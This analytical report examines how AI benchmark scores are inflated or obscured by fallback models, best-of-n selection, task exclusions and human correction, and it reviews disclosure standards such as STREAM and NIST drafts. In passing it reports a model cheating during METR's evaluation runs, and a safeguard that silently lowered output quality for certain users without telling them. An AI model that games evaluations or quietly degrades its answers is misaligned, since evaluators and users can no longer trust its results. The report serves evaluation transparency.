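On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th, while its composite score hardly changed. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5.1 scores slightly higher than Opus 5 with fallback and slightly lower without it. Both gaps are small enough to be noise, but a developer that wanted to claim the lead could report whichever result put its model ahead.

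Neither column measures what Fable 5.1 could do by itself. On SRE Bench, a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The percentages imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the other 67 tasks, or 42%, and that 32 of the 195 assisted tasks were solved, or 16%. Without classifiers, its score could have been anywhere from 10.7% to 85%. The 42% isn't a reliable estimate of that score, because the classifiers determined which tasks went unassisted, and those may have been easier.

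An assisted task can't always be credited to one model. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of its biology benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median such case, the model had already run four commands. A fallback model that takes over at that point may start with much of the work done.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports two comparisons. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed without help, Fable 5 passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. On all tasks, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%. The first comparison is fair because it scores every model on the same reduced list, but it holds only for the kinds of task that Anthropic's classifiers do not flag.

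Under the availability test, the score with fallback is the right one for people who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's own apps, which switched models automatically at launch. API customers got a refusal unless they had enabled the fallback, so the lower score was a better guide for those who hadn't enabled it. A ranking can mix systems that use a fallback with systems that don't. In September, Artificial Analysis had Fable 5.1 "with fallback" tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53. That is a fair comparison of the two products, but it doesn't show that the models are equally capable.

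Evaluators also have to notice the switch. In the Fable 5 tests, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, recorded it in a separate log entry. For Opus 5.5, Blake reports that the response itself names the model that answered, though monitoring software may not check for it there. One safeguard in Fable 5 originally left no such trace. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes an intervention that made the model less useful to anyone it detected building a competing frontier AI, without switching to another model or telling the user. An evaluator measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research could have recorded a reduced score without knowing it was reduced. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and its later announcement that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

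Scores with safeguards can also go out of date while the model stays the same. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and re-released it with a new cybersecurity classifier, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported a drop of roughly 10 points on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in diagnosing faults from system data, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On a test of professional-services work, the score hardly changed. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier, which fits the pattern, but confirming this would require a rerun with the classifier switched off. Scores may also rise without any new training. Anthropic calls the wide safety margin on Opus 5.5 temporary and is trying to make its classifiers block fewer harmless requests.

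### Overstating a product, understating a danger

Suppose a model solves 12 of 100 hacking tasks with its public safeguards on and 40 with them off. With the safeguards off, ten attempts at each task and a program that can check the results, it solves 70. A security firm that buys the public product after reading about the 70 will be disappointed. A regulator who sees only the 12 will think the model much less dangerous than it would be if someone stole it or got past the safeguards. For customers with special access, such as the verified security professionals to whom Anthropic plans to give broader use of Opus 5.5, the 40 may be the best guide.

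*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* objects that a score without classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't reach. That is a good reason to keep such scores out of advertisements. The objection is much weaker for a risk assessment, which has to cover what happens if the safeguards fail.

When it isn't clear which post-processing steps people will have, the evaluator can choose the score that makes the claim harder to support. That means leaving out the doubtful steps when claiming that a product can do the work, and including them when claiming that a model is not dangerous. Google's first figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AI research tasks was 0.15, before a recalculation raised it to about 0.72. The first figure would have been a cautious claim about the model's capability, but it was weak evidence that the model was safe.

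## Reporting raw and processed scores side by side

Evaluators can usually report both raw and processed scores, because the original outputs exist before anyone repairs, selects or edits them. Publishing both, with a line for each step between them, lets customers and regulators use whichever score answers their question.

### A disclosure for 200 tasks

In an invented evaluation, a developer tests Model A on 200 engineering calculations and publishes a score of 65.3%. The model's first complete outputs solved 80 tasks, so the raw score is 40%. This table accounts for the rest:

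| Step | Rule | Fixed in advance? | Applied by | Tasks gained / lost | Cost | Score after step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | One attempt at each task | Yes | Model A | – | $40 | 80/200 = 40.0% |
| Format repair | Convert units and number formats if the code can't read an answer | Yes | A script | 8 / 0 | Under $1 | 88/200 = 44.0% |
| Best of four | Make three more attempts at every task and pick one answer without the key | Yes | A second model | 30 / 6 | $130 | 112/200 = 56.0% |
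| Exclusion | Read the 88 unsolved tasks and remove ambiguous ones | No | One reviewer | 0 / 0 (10 removed) | $270 | 112/190 = 58.9% |
| Human correction | Spend 20 minutes on each of the 78 failed answers | No | Two engineers who knew which answers had failed | 12 / 0 | $2,340 | 124/190 = 65.3% |

The third column shows where knowing the results could have influenced a decision. A reader who trusts only the rules the developer set beforehand can use 56% as the score.

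Gains and losses should be reported separately because a net gain can hide losses. The selector produced a net gain of 24 solved tasks but discarded six correct answers. The engineers could not have lost any correct answers, because they only edited answers that had already failed.

Each task solved by a first output cost 50 cents, while each extra solved task cost about $5 through selection and $195 through human correction.

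Every row also needs the number of tasks solved and the number scored, because percentages alone can mislead. *It's Not the Size* (2026) tested a small model in a multi-stage pipeline on 24 tasks, then removed stages to see what each contributed. Without the verification and recovery stages, the success rate appeared to rise from 83.3% to 90.9%. Both versions had solved 20 tasks, but two runs of the shorter pipeline hit a technical error and were excluded from its total. The paper notes this, and a reader could also have spotted it from "20/24" and "20/22".

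Model A attempted all ten excluded tasks, so its score on the full list before human correction is exactly 56%. The engineers never worked on those ten, so the final score on the full list could be anywhere from 62% to 67%.

### How the order changes the credit

In the table, exclusion adds 2.9 points. If the engineers had made the same 12 corrections first, the score would have gone from 56% to 62%, and exclusion would then have raised it to 65.3%, a gain of 3.3 points. The final score is the same, but the credit moves between the steps. Removing ten unsolved tasks adds

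x/190 − x/200 = x/3,800

where x is the number of tasks solved so far. Exclusion would have added only 2.1 points if it had come straight after the first outputs.

Steps that fix the same tasks can affect each other much more. Suppose the developer regrades the stored attempts without format repair, reruns the selector and gets 109 solved tasks instead of 112. Repair then adds eight tasks if it comes before selection but only three if it comes after, because many tasks with an unreadable first answer had a readable answer in one of the other three attempts.

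One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each step's contribution over every possible order. Repair would be credited with (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5 tasks and selection with (24 + 29)/2 = 26.5, which add up to the 32 tasks they gained together. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses it to explain why a forecast of loan losses was wrong, because replacing the forecast's components one at a time gives results that depend on an arbitrary order. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies it to an AI agent with four modules by testing all 16 combinations of old and new modules.

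Model A's evaluation also has four steps after the first output, which gives 16 combinations. Eight include human correction, and each of those eight would need its own round of editing, preferably by engineers who hadn't seen the answers. Averaging over all orders is therefore practical for automatic steps but seldom for human ones.

The average can also hide how little a component helps on its own. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) studied search agents before and after reinforcement learning by giving the trained version some of the agent's roles and the untrained version the others. For one Llama model, giving the trained version only the reasoning role raised the score by 0.1 points, yet that role's Shapley value was 10.3. Nearly all its benefit appeared only when the trained version took over other roles too. Reporting only the 10.3 would mislead anyone planning to add that component alone.

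A disclosure can usually just list the steps in the order they happened and state that the list is in that order. If a step is easy to switch off, the developer can also report the final score without that step.

### Two scores from the same tasks

Format repair fixed eight of the 200 tasks and broke none, raising the score from 40% to 44%. The 95% confidence intervals for the two scores overlap (about 33% to 47% and 37% to 51%), but that doesn't mean the repair made no difference.

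The raw and processed scores come from the same 200 tasks, so it is a mistake to treat them as if they came from separate sets. If the tasks happen to be easy, both scores will be too high, and much of that error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The AAIMES Network warns that overlapping intervals may leave no statistical reason to rank one model above another, but that is too cautious as a general rule when both scores come from the same tasks.

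Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the differences on individual tasks. For tasks marked right or wrong, with g gained and l lost out of n, his formula for the standard error of the difference is approximately

√(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

A reader can therefore calculate the standard error from the disclosure table. For format repair, it is √(8 − 64/200)/200, or 1.4 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval.

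| Change | Gain in points | 95% interval, ignoring the pairing | 95% interval, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format repair | 4.0 | −5.7 to 13.7 | 1.3 to 6.7 |
| Best of four | 12.0 | 2.3 to 21.7 | 6.4 to 17.6 |
| Human correction | 6.3 | −3.4 to 16.1 | 2.9 to 9.8 |
| All steps, 40.0% to 65.3% | 25.3 | 15.7 to 34.9 | about 18 to 32 |

The last row needs another method because exclusion changed the denominator. A bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results, handles this easily:

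1. Make a list with one row per task, giving its result after every step and whether the reviewer excluded it.
2. Draw 200 rows at random with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate both scores from the drawn rows, leaving excluded tasks out of the processed score only.
4. Record the difference, repeat 10,000 times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

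The raw and processed scores must come from the same draw of test items. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) evaluates every method on the same random lists of test items.

The evaluator should draw whole tasks rather than individual attempts. Model A made 800 attempts, but four attempts at one task give less information about its general ability than one attempt at each of four tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which ran 15 tasks five times each, drew each task together with all its repetitions. Treating every attempt as independent would typically have made its intervals too narrow by a factor of about 1.5. Tasks that share a source, such as several questions about one diagram, should also stay together in the draw.

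Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's outputs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that this randomness usually adds more uncertainty to a paired difference than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for a clear result without pairing, or by 8 points with it. If the evaluator also averages over many attempts, 2 to 4 points can be enough. Model A's developer already has four attempts at every task, so it could publish their average success rate beside the 40% without running any more.

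None of these intervals includes the uncertainty from judgement calls. The bootstrap holds the ten exclusions and the two engineers fixed, but another reviewer might have removed different tasks, and other engineers might have fixed more or fewer answers.

### A published example

Most published reports with more than one score don't provide this kind of table. ARC Prize clearly labelled both of GPT-6 Astra's scores and explained what each one measures, but its second harness turned on two features at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol come from counting the same runs in different ways, not from successive processing steps.

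Moghe and Chin's *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) is probably the best step-by-step example from 2025 or 2026. They ran one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, with increasingly elaborate harnesses on 400 public grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the model has to apply that rule to a new grid.

| Set-up | Answers allowed | Score | Change in points (95% paired interval) | Cost per task |
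|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | 15.5% | – | $0.002 |
| Written reasoning first | 1 | 30.0% | +14.5 (9.75 to 19.25) | $0.004 |
| Pipeline | 1 | 54.75% | +24.75 (20.0 to 29.5) | $0.25 |
| Same pipeline | 2 | 57.5% | +2.75 (1.25 to 4.5) | $0.25 |
| Pipeline with new exploration | 2 | 67.25% | +9.75 (6.5 to 13.25) | $0.62 |

In the pipeline, five agents look for patterns and another five write programs based on those patterns. The harness runs each program on the example pairs and submits the one that reproduces the most pairs. In the last set-up, an agent whose program fails can request a new search for patterns.

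Moghe and Chin also measured the selector's contribution separately. A program picked at random from the pipeline's five would have been right 46.4% of the time, so choosing by performance on the examples added about 8 points. They tested two other components by removing them. The score fell by 5.75 points without a scratchpad for private notes, and by only 0.75 points, with an interval that included zero, without a chance to revise failed programs.

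They don't list the tasks gained and lost at each step, but their results show how many the last step gained and lost. The final set-up solved 45 puzzles that the pipeline had missed, and its net gain was 39, so it must have missed six that the pipeline had solved. Miller's formula then gives a margin of 3.4 points either way, which matches their bootstrap. Without pairing, the margin would have been about 6.6 points.

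The study has weaknesses that also affect Model A's table. Moghe and Chin chose the pipeline's settings by looking at results on the same 400 puzzles, so the later scores may be somewhat too high. They disclose this, and report that similar settings scored within a few points. Their headline gain of about 52 points is the difference between a score for one answer and a score for two. The study had no exclusions or human corrections, so it doesn't show how to report these steps, which depend most on judgement.

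### The headline and its footnote

Few readers will study a table, so the headline has to carry the most important facts. For Model A it could be:

> Model A solved 40% of 200 engineering problems on its first attempt, and 65.3% of 190 after four attempts per problem and corrections by engineers.

The footnote could then be:

> The 65.3% score (124 of 190 tasks) includes automatic format repair, a second model's choice among four attempts, and corrections by two engineers who knew which answers had failed. After seeing the results, we removed ten unsolved tasks as ambiguous. Without the engineers' corrections and the task removals, the score was 56% (112 of 200).

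The raw score comes first because readers are most likely to misjudge it when it is missing. Buntz (2026) used this order in a news headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, which gives the score from the standard harness first and then the reason for the higher one.

Reporting only "65%" would mislead almost everyone who used the figure. A firm that planned to run 1,000 similar problems through Model A would expect about 650 right answers, but it would get about 400 from single attempts, or about 560 if it also used the repair script, the extra attempts and the selector. Human correction fails the availability test because the firm would have no hidden grader to identify the wrong answers. The firm would also misjudge the price, because the whole process cost about $22 for each task counted as solved.

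A disclosure also needs a date and a note of any later changes. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found changes to five metrics. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. Changing an older model's score changes how much the new model appears to improve on it, even if the new model's score stays the same. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that developers should have to explain such revisions.

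### Comparing Model A with a rival

Suppose Model B's developer reports 50% on all 200 tasks from first outputs. Next to Model A's 65% alone, Model B looks 15 points worse. If both developers used the same prompt, harness and grader, the valid comparison is with Model A's 40%, which puts Model B 10 points ahead. A 10-point gap is barely a clear difference if readers have only the two totals, but results for each task would let them make a paired comparison. By a rule of thumb from Wang, the standard error of a paired difference between two models is usually about the same as that of a single score, so a gap of about 7 points would be clear here.

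A best-of-four score for Model B should appear beside Model A's 56% if both models were evaluated with the same repair rule and selector. If the selectors differ, the comparison is between two complete systems rather than two models.

Scoring both models on the same 190 tasks still favors Model A, because the reviewer picked the ten exclusions from Model A's failures. If Model B had also solved 112 of the 200 tasks, including six of those ten, the models would tie on the full set. On the remaining 190 tasks, Model A would lead by about three points, with 112 solved (58.9%) to Model B's 106 (55.8%).

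The 65.3% is comparable only with a score for Model B after equally skilled engineers have corrected its failures under the same rules and time limit. Even then, the scores would measure the combined work of the engineers and the models.

Readers will often lack the details they need to match two scores. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the output limit. Some of those settings may appear in documents missing from their database. But if neither developer can supply them, the remedy is to run both models again.

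The ranking can also depend on which steps are used, even when every model goes through the same ones. Moghe and Chin repeated their experiment with a second open model, Qwen3-235B, on 99 of the puzzles. With plain answers, Qwen3 scored 17.2% and DeepSeek 15.2%, a difference of two puzzles. With the most elaborate harness, Qwen3 scored 54.5% and DeepSeek 69.7%. Both comparisons are valid, but a developer choosing a model for that harness should use the second.

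## What the proposed disclosure standards require

Several groups have proposed rules, nearly all voluntary, for reporting AI evaluations. A developer could follow most of them without publishing anything like the table for Model A. The proposals cover grading and safeguards at length but retries and discarded runs much less, and those written for benchmarks hardly cover human help.

### STREAM

The most detailed proposal is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers the part of a model report about benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. No law or regulator requires it. Companies can use it as a checklist for their own reports, and outsiders can grade reports against it.

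STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and the other half for including a list of further details. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The grade covers only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it describes the test well enough for a reader to see its flaws.

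Several criteria deal with the steps between output and score. The report must state how many tasks the model attempted. If the original test had more, full credit also requires the original total and the reason for choosing the subset. OpenAI's note about running 477 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks would probably pass. The report must also describe the prompts, tools, scaffolding and how the developer sampled answers (the standard's example is best-of-n). Full credit requires settings such as temperature and time or token limits. The report must at least state which safeguards were active and whether the testers tried to bypass them.

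The standards are most detailed on grading. If people graded the answers, the report must give their qualifications and state whether they knew which answers came from a model. For full credit, it must also give the number of graders per answer, a measure of how well they agreed and the method for settling disputes. If a model did the grading, the report should name it, describe any changes made to it, include an example of its prompt and state how closely its grades matched those of human graders.

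STREAM is weaker on selection and retries. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with an invented passage for each criterion. In the passage on elicitation, the developer generates five responses to each question, keeps the highest-scoring one, and then makes up to three more attempts at questions that scored low. Both steps rely on grades that nobody would have outside the test.

The passage discloses these steps, and a developer might have good reasons for them when looking for the worst a model can do. But the criterion doesn't require the developer to publish the score without them. Another criterion calls for results under alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, but according to a footnote, changing only the sampling strategy typically doesn't count. A developer that ran no alternative conditions can still get full credit by explaining why. So a report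 could probably satisfy STREAM in full while giving only a best-of-five score.

In the invented results that accompany that criterion, a model averages 47.3% over five runs in the standard set-up and 52.6% with additional scaffolding. It then scores 63.7% with higher limits on time and tokens and the best of five answers. The last set-up changes two things at once, so a reader can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from choosing among answers.

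### Guidance from governments

In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks of language models. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. One of its three sections covers analysing and reporting results.

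NIST took comments on the initial public draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers pointed the agency to their findings on the reliability of AI agents. NIST released a separate draft, AI 200-2, in August. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations and was open for comment until 6 October.

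NAAIMES, an international network, published a best-practice guide in July 2026 that drew on AI 800-2 and still linked to its January draft. The guide is mainly for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Its advice is not binding on the network's ten members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

The guide is more precise than STREAM about how results from multiple trials are combined. It notes that pass@k, a majority vote and a mean over trials measure different things, and tells evaluators to document which one they used. It also tells them to document the number of trials per task, and whether safeguards were on or off and why.

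NAAIMES makes the unusual recommendation that evaluators keep a clear record of the settings they tried and rejected, with the reason for their final choice. A reader with this record could see that a headline score was the best of six configurations, as it was for one of GPT-6 Astra's results. But the guide mostly covers what evaluators should record and keep, and doesn't specify how much of it they should publish.

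Canada's post in a series from the AAIMES Network proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Under method, it lists the equation or code used to calculate a score and the prompt and version of any model grader. It doesn't mention selectors, retries or exclusions by name, so whether an evaluator would disclose them depends on how broadly they read "method".

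The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to law. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. NAAIMES notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result reflects what the test was meant to measure, not a fault in the set-up. External validity means that the result also holds outside the test.

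Reproducibility matters most here, because nobody can reproduce a best-of-five score without knowing that there were five attempts and how the evaluator chose among them. The public may still not learn this, because companies that sign the code submit their model reports to the EU's AI Office, and the version that customers read could omit the selection rule.

### Records and checklists

Evaluation Cards, by contrast, don't require evaluators to fill in a form. The system, from a research group, the EvalEval Coalition, gathers already published results and puts them in a common format. It then flags missing settings, incomplete documentation and differences in set-up between reports of the same test. Reuel and colleagues call it a permissive standard, meaning that a partly filled card is still acceptable.

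Each score has an address in a five-level hierarchy: the family of tests, any composite index, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the metric. This helps with some of the mismatches described earlier. For instance, pass@1 and pass@5 on the same benchmark should have different addresses because they are different metrics.

The check for missing settings is less helpful for post-processing. Its main inputs are the temperature and a related sampling setting, the output limit, the prompt template and the reasoning setting. These all affect how a model generates an answer, not what happens to the answer afterwards, so a result could pass the check even if the developer had retried every failure.

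MI-CLEAR-LLM, a 2024 checklist for studies of how accurately language models perform in health care, already asks authors to explain how they dealt with randomness in the model's answers, including how many times they submitted each query and how they handled differing results. Authors can answer in one sentence, which would tell readers whether a score is an average over five attempts or the result of a vote among five.

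### Seven steps in three standards

The table compares STREAM with the two documents from the government network. "Required" means a report needs the item for full marks, "recommended" means the text advises evaluators to document or disclose it, and "absent" means no item specifically covers it.

| Step | STREAM | NAAIMES guide | AAIMES Network post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Required | Recommended | Recommended, in general terms |
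| Selection rule | Required | Recommended | Absent |
| Retries | Absent, but included in an example | Recommended for reruns after faults | Absent |
| Exclusions | Required for tasks, absent for runs | Recommended for splitting the test data | Absent |
| Extraction and grading | Grading required, extraction absent | Recommended | Recommended |
| Human intervention | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Safeguards | Required | Recommended | Absent |

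Some of the gaps reflect the scope of the documents. The standards in the table are mainly about tests that run without a person in the loop, so their authors had little reason to ask about hints or edits. The missing items on retries and discarded runs are harder to explain. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated, and STREAM has no criterion that clearly asks for that rule. (It does ask developers to flag scoring details that could affect the results, so a careful developer might include it there.)

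Because there is no item on extraction, a report could describe the answer key, the format and the scoring in detail and still omit the text-matching rule, which made a very large difference on RedSage-Bench. STREAM requires developers to explain unusual scoring, but this helps only if they realise that their extraction code is unusual.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Preregistration means writing down the plan of a study before collecting the data. Researchers in medicine and psychology use it to stop themselves from choosing an analysis afterwards because it gives the result they want. NAAIMES calls it best practice for AI evaluations. In its version, evaluators document, review and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they start working with the model.

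STREAM requires a developer to state what results would have changed its judgement of the risk, and whether it registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outside body. The developer must also say whether it set the thresholds for individual tests before or after running them. It may revise an interpretation later if it says so.

These criteria do not specify the processing, and two of STREAM's invented examples show why that matters. In one, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous level of skill. In the other, described above, a model scores 52.6% averaged over five runs and 63.7% with higher limits and the best of five answers. If both examples came from a single evaluation, the developer could keep its 60% threshold and still decide, after seeing the results, whether the model scored above or below it.

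To prevent this, the registration would have to fix the number of attempts, the selector, the events that trigger a retry and the rule for dropping a task. A registration for Model A would have covered the first three rows of the table and ruled out the last two, unless the developer reported them as later additions. A developer can't foresee every technical fault but can register a general rule, such as rerunning all affected tasks whether the model passed or failed them.

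A registration also can't help much if the evaluator has already tuned the prompts on the same questions, so NAAIMES recommends splitting the tasks into three groups. The evaluator explores two to five tasks by hand, tunes the prompts and settings on about 70–80%, and uses the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The evaluator should not look at this last group before scoring. Moghe and Chin tuned and scored their pipeline on the same puzzles, so they would not have met this standard.

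The split makes the final score less precise. On a benchmark with 200 tasks, it might leave 46 for the final score. If the model solves about half, the 95% margin of error grows from 7 points to 14, which is too large for the test to detect most of the effects in Model A's table. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that a very large test doesn't need to set aside as large a share for tuning. With a small test, it may be better to tune on a different benchmark.

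Evaluation Cards leave preregistration out of their main fields because the cards are built from published documents, which seldom record what an evaluator planned. Reuel and colleagues would link to separate registration systems instead.

### Interaction cards and levels of autonomy

Mathematicians need a way to report human help, and the benchmark standards don't provide one. In their paper on the agent Aletheia, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose two tools for this. One is the human–AI interaction card, a short record of how people and an AI system worked together on a result. The team also used this card for its First Proof submission. The other tool is a pair of scales, modelled loosely on the car industry's levels for self-driving vehicles.

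One scale is for autonomy. H stands for work that is primarily human, with some input from AI, C for collaboration, and A for work that is essentially autonomous. The other scale is for mathematical significance:

| Level | Significance |
|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty |
| 1 | Minor novelty |
| 2 | Publishable research |
| 3 | Major advance |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough |

Separating how much the system did on its own from how important the result is helps because news reports tend to conflate them. A system can work entirely alone on a trivial problem or contribute one small step to a major proof.

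The team's highest-rated autonomous result is a paper on eigenweights, which are constants in a branch of number theory and geometry. Three mathematicians had worked out some of them but didn't know how to find them all. A Google model first solved a family of cases whose answer the mathematicians already knew. The team then gave Aletheia the general problem, and it found a method from a different field that the mathematicians did not know. Feng and colleagues rate the result A2, meaning publishable research that is essentially autonomous. The autonomy rating covers only the mathematics, since people wrote the paper.

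The agent also contributed intermediate results to two papers that people had largely worked out, improving on their existing proofs. Those belong under H. The team doesn't claim that any of its results reaches level 3.

These labels record who did the mathematics but not how often the system failed. Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051 is rated A1 (autonomous, with minor novelty). It would have the same rating if Aletheia had attempted only that problem rather than 700. Readers need the number of attempts as well as the label to judge what the agent can do.

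Significance is also a matter of opinion, and the developer rated its own work. The ratings look fairly modest. The team gave three of its Erdős results a 0 and left out another, problem 397, because it was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues say that mathematicians should settle the details of any such scale. Ratings from an independent panel would be more convincing, although few people would be qualified to serve on it.

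### Three model reports against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) grades the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro on how far they fall short of STREAM. All three reports came out in spring or early summer 2025, before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues, who helped write STREAM, chose them because they were among the most detailed of the time. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or too little to grade.

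Two analysts separately graded the reporting for most of the tests, though only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then discussed the grades and voted in the few cases where they couldn't agree. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before settling the final grades.

The number of criteria that apply varies from test to test, partly because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

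| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | The best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

A developer that copied the best available example for each criterion would have met 16 of the 23 at least in part, including eight in full. Reed and colleagues take this to suggest that companies could improve considerably just by borrowing from each other. For example, Google's report gave confidence intervals for a virology test, while the other two reports gave human scores for it.

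No report met any of the remaining seven criteria, even in part. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: an example question from each test, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Elicitation matters most for the processing of scores because it is the criterion that covers best-of-n. A report could describe its prompts and tools but still score zero on elicitation if it left out its sampling, because even half a point requires every element of the minimum.

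A missing detail can also hide a difference between models. On the virology test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1, which suggested that the newer model was no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version recommended by the test's designers, SecureBio, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it used, but SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so the company could hardly have explained how its version differed from the recommended one.

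In another case, Reed and colleagues added human expert scores to Google's chart of six tests, which changes how worrying the results look. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. Reed and colleagues caution that the virology comparison unfairly favors Gemini, because its score comes from the easier version of the test and the experts' scores come from the harder one.

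Three reports from one season are a small sample, and the graders had helped write the standard. Reed and colleagues accept that others might grade some criteria differently, and say that reports seem to have become more detailed over time. The grades are best read as a baseline from before STREAM, and can't show whether anyone has followed it since.

The data behind Evaluation Cards, from June 2026, are more recent and much broader, though they measure different things. For results reported by both a developer and an outside party, Reuel and colleagues found that the outside reports included 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' own reports included 0.0%. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was usually no second score to check against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the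 study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Different harnesses and selection rules could explain many of these differences, but too few settings were recorded to tell how many.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is the extra work, since developers write model reports in a hurry. McCaslin and colleagues reply that companies can follow STREAM by describing what they already do, and that a few sentences are enough for many criteria. They also supply a three-page template. Their reply is convincing for most of the items about processing, because the number of attempts, the selection rule and the list of dropped tasks are already in the evaluator's code or logs and take almost no effort to publish.

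Some of the extra experiments take considerable work. A human baseline may require weeks of experts' time, and testing a model with and without safeguards can double the number of runs. STREAM therefore accepts an explanation, such as a rough cost estimate, in place of the human baseline. The AAIMES Network would also adjust its expectations to the system's risk and potential impact. That seems sensible, although a developer who decides for itself that a system is low-risk also decides how much it has to disclose. The network says it is still an open question which practices evaluators with small budgets should prioritize.

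Reuel and colleagues are more sceptical of forms of any kind. They say checklists duplicate work teams have already done for model reports, and that few people have used them. Automatic collection avoids the extra work, but a program can't collect a selection rule that the developer never published, so somebody still has to write the rule down once.

Reed and colleagues suspect that some developers leave out details of elicitation because these could be commercially valuable. They propose that developers give the full details to an independent body, which can confirm publicly that the work followed good practice. A company might reasonably use this arrangement to keep a carefully designed prompt or harness secret. It has much less reason to hide that it made five attempts and kept the best, because that would help a competitor very little.

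The risk of misuse is more serious for tests of dangerous skills. An example question about a pathogen could help the wrong person, and a full account of how testers got past a safeguard would amount to instructions. McCaslin and colleagues would black out the dangerous parts of a question, as OpenAI did in an earlier study, but leave enough to show how hard it was. STREAM doesn't penalise a developer for leaving out sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and provides a statement about them. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to omit from public reports anything that would help an attacker, and to describe the data and set-up in general terms.

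Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because later models may train on them. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing a single example poses far less risk than publishing the whole set. Neither this concern nor misuse justifies withholding the number of retries or exclusions, because those counts contain no information about the questions.

Some developers prefer to weigh all the evidence together and may object that they can't register a fixed rule for doing so. Reed and colleagues think this preference can be justified while the science is young. They suggest that these developers publish examples of results that would indicate a higher risk than expected, without promising to follow them mechanically. Readers could then compare these examples with the final decision, but a company could still explain away an awkward result.

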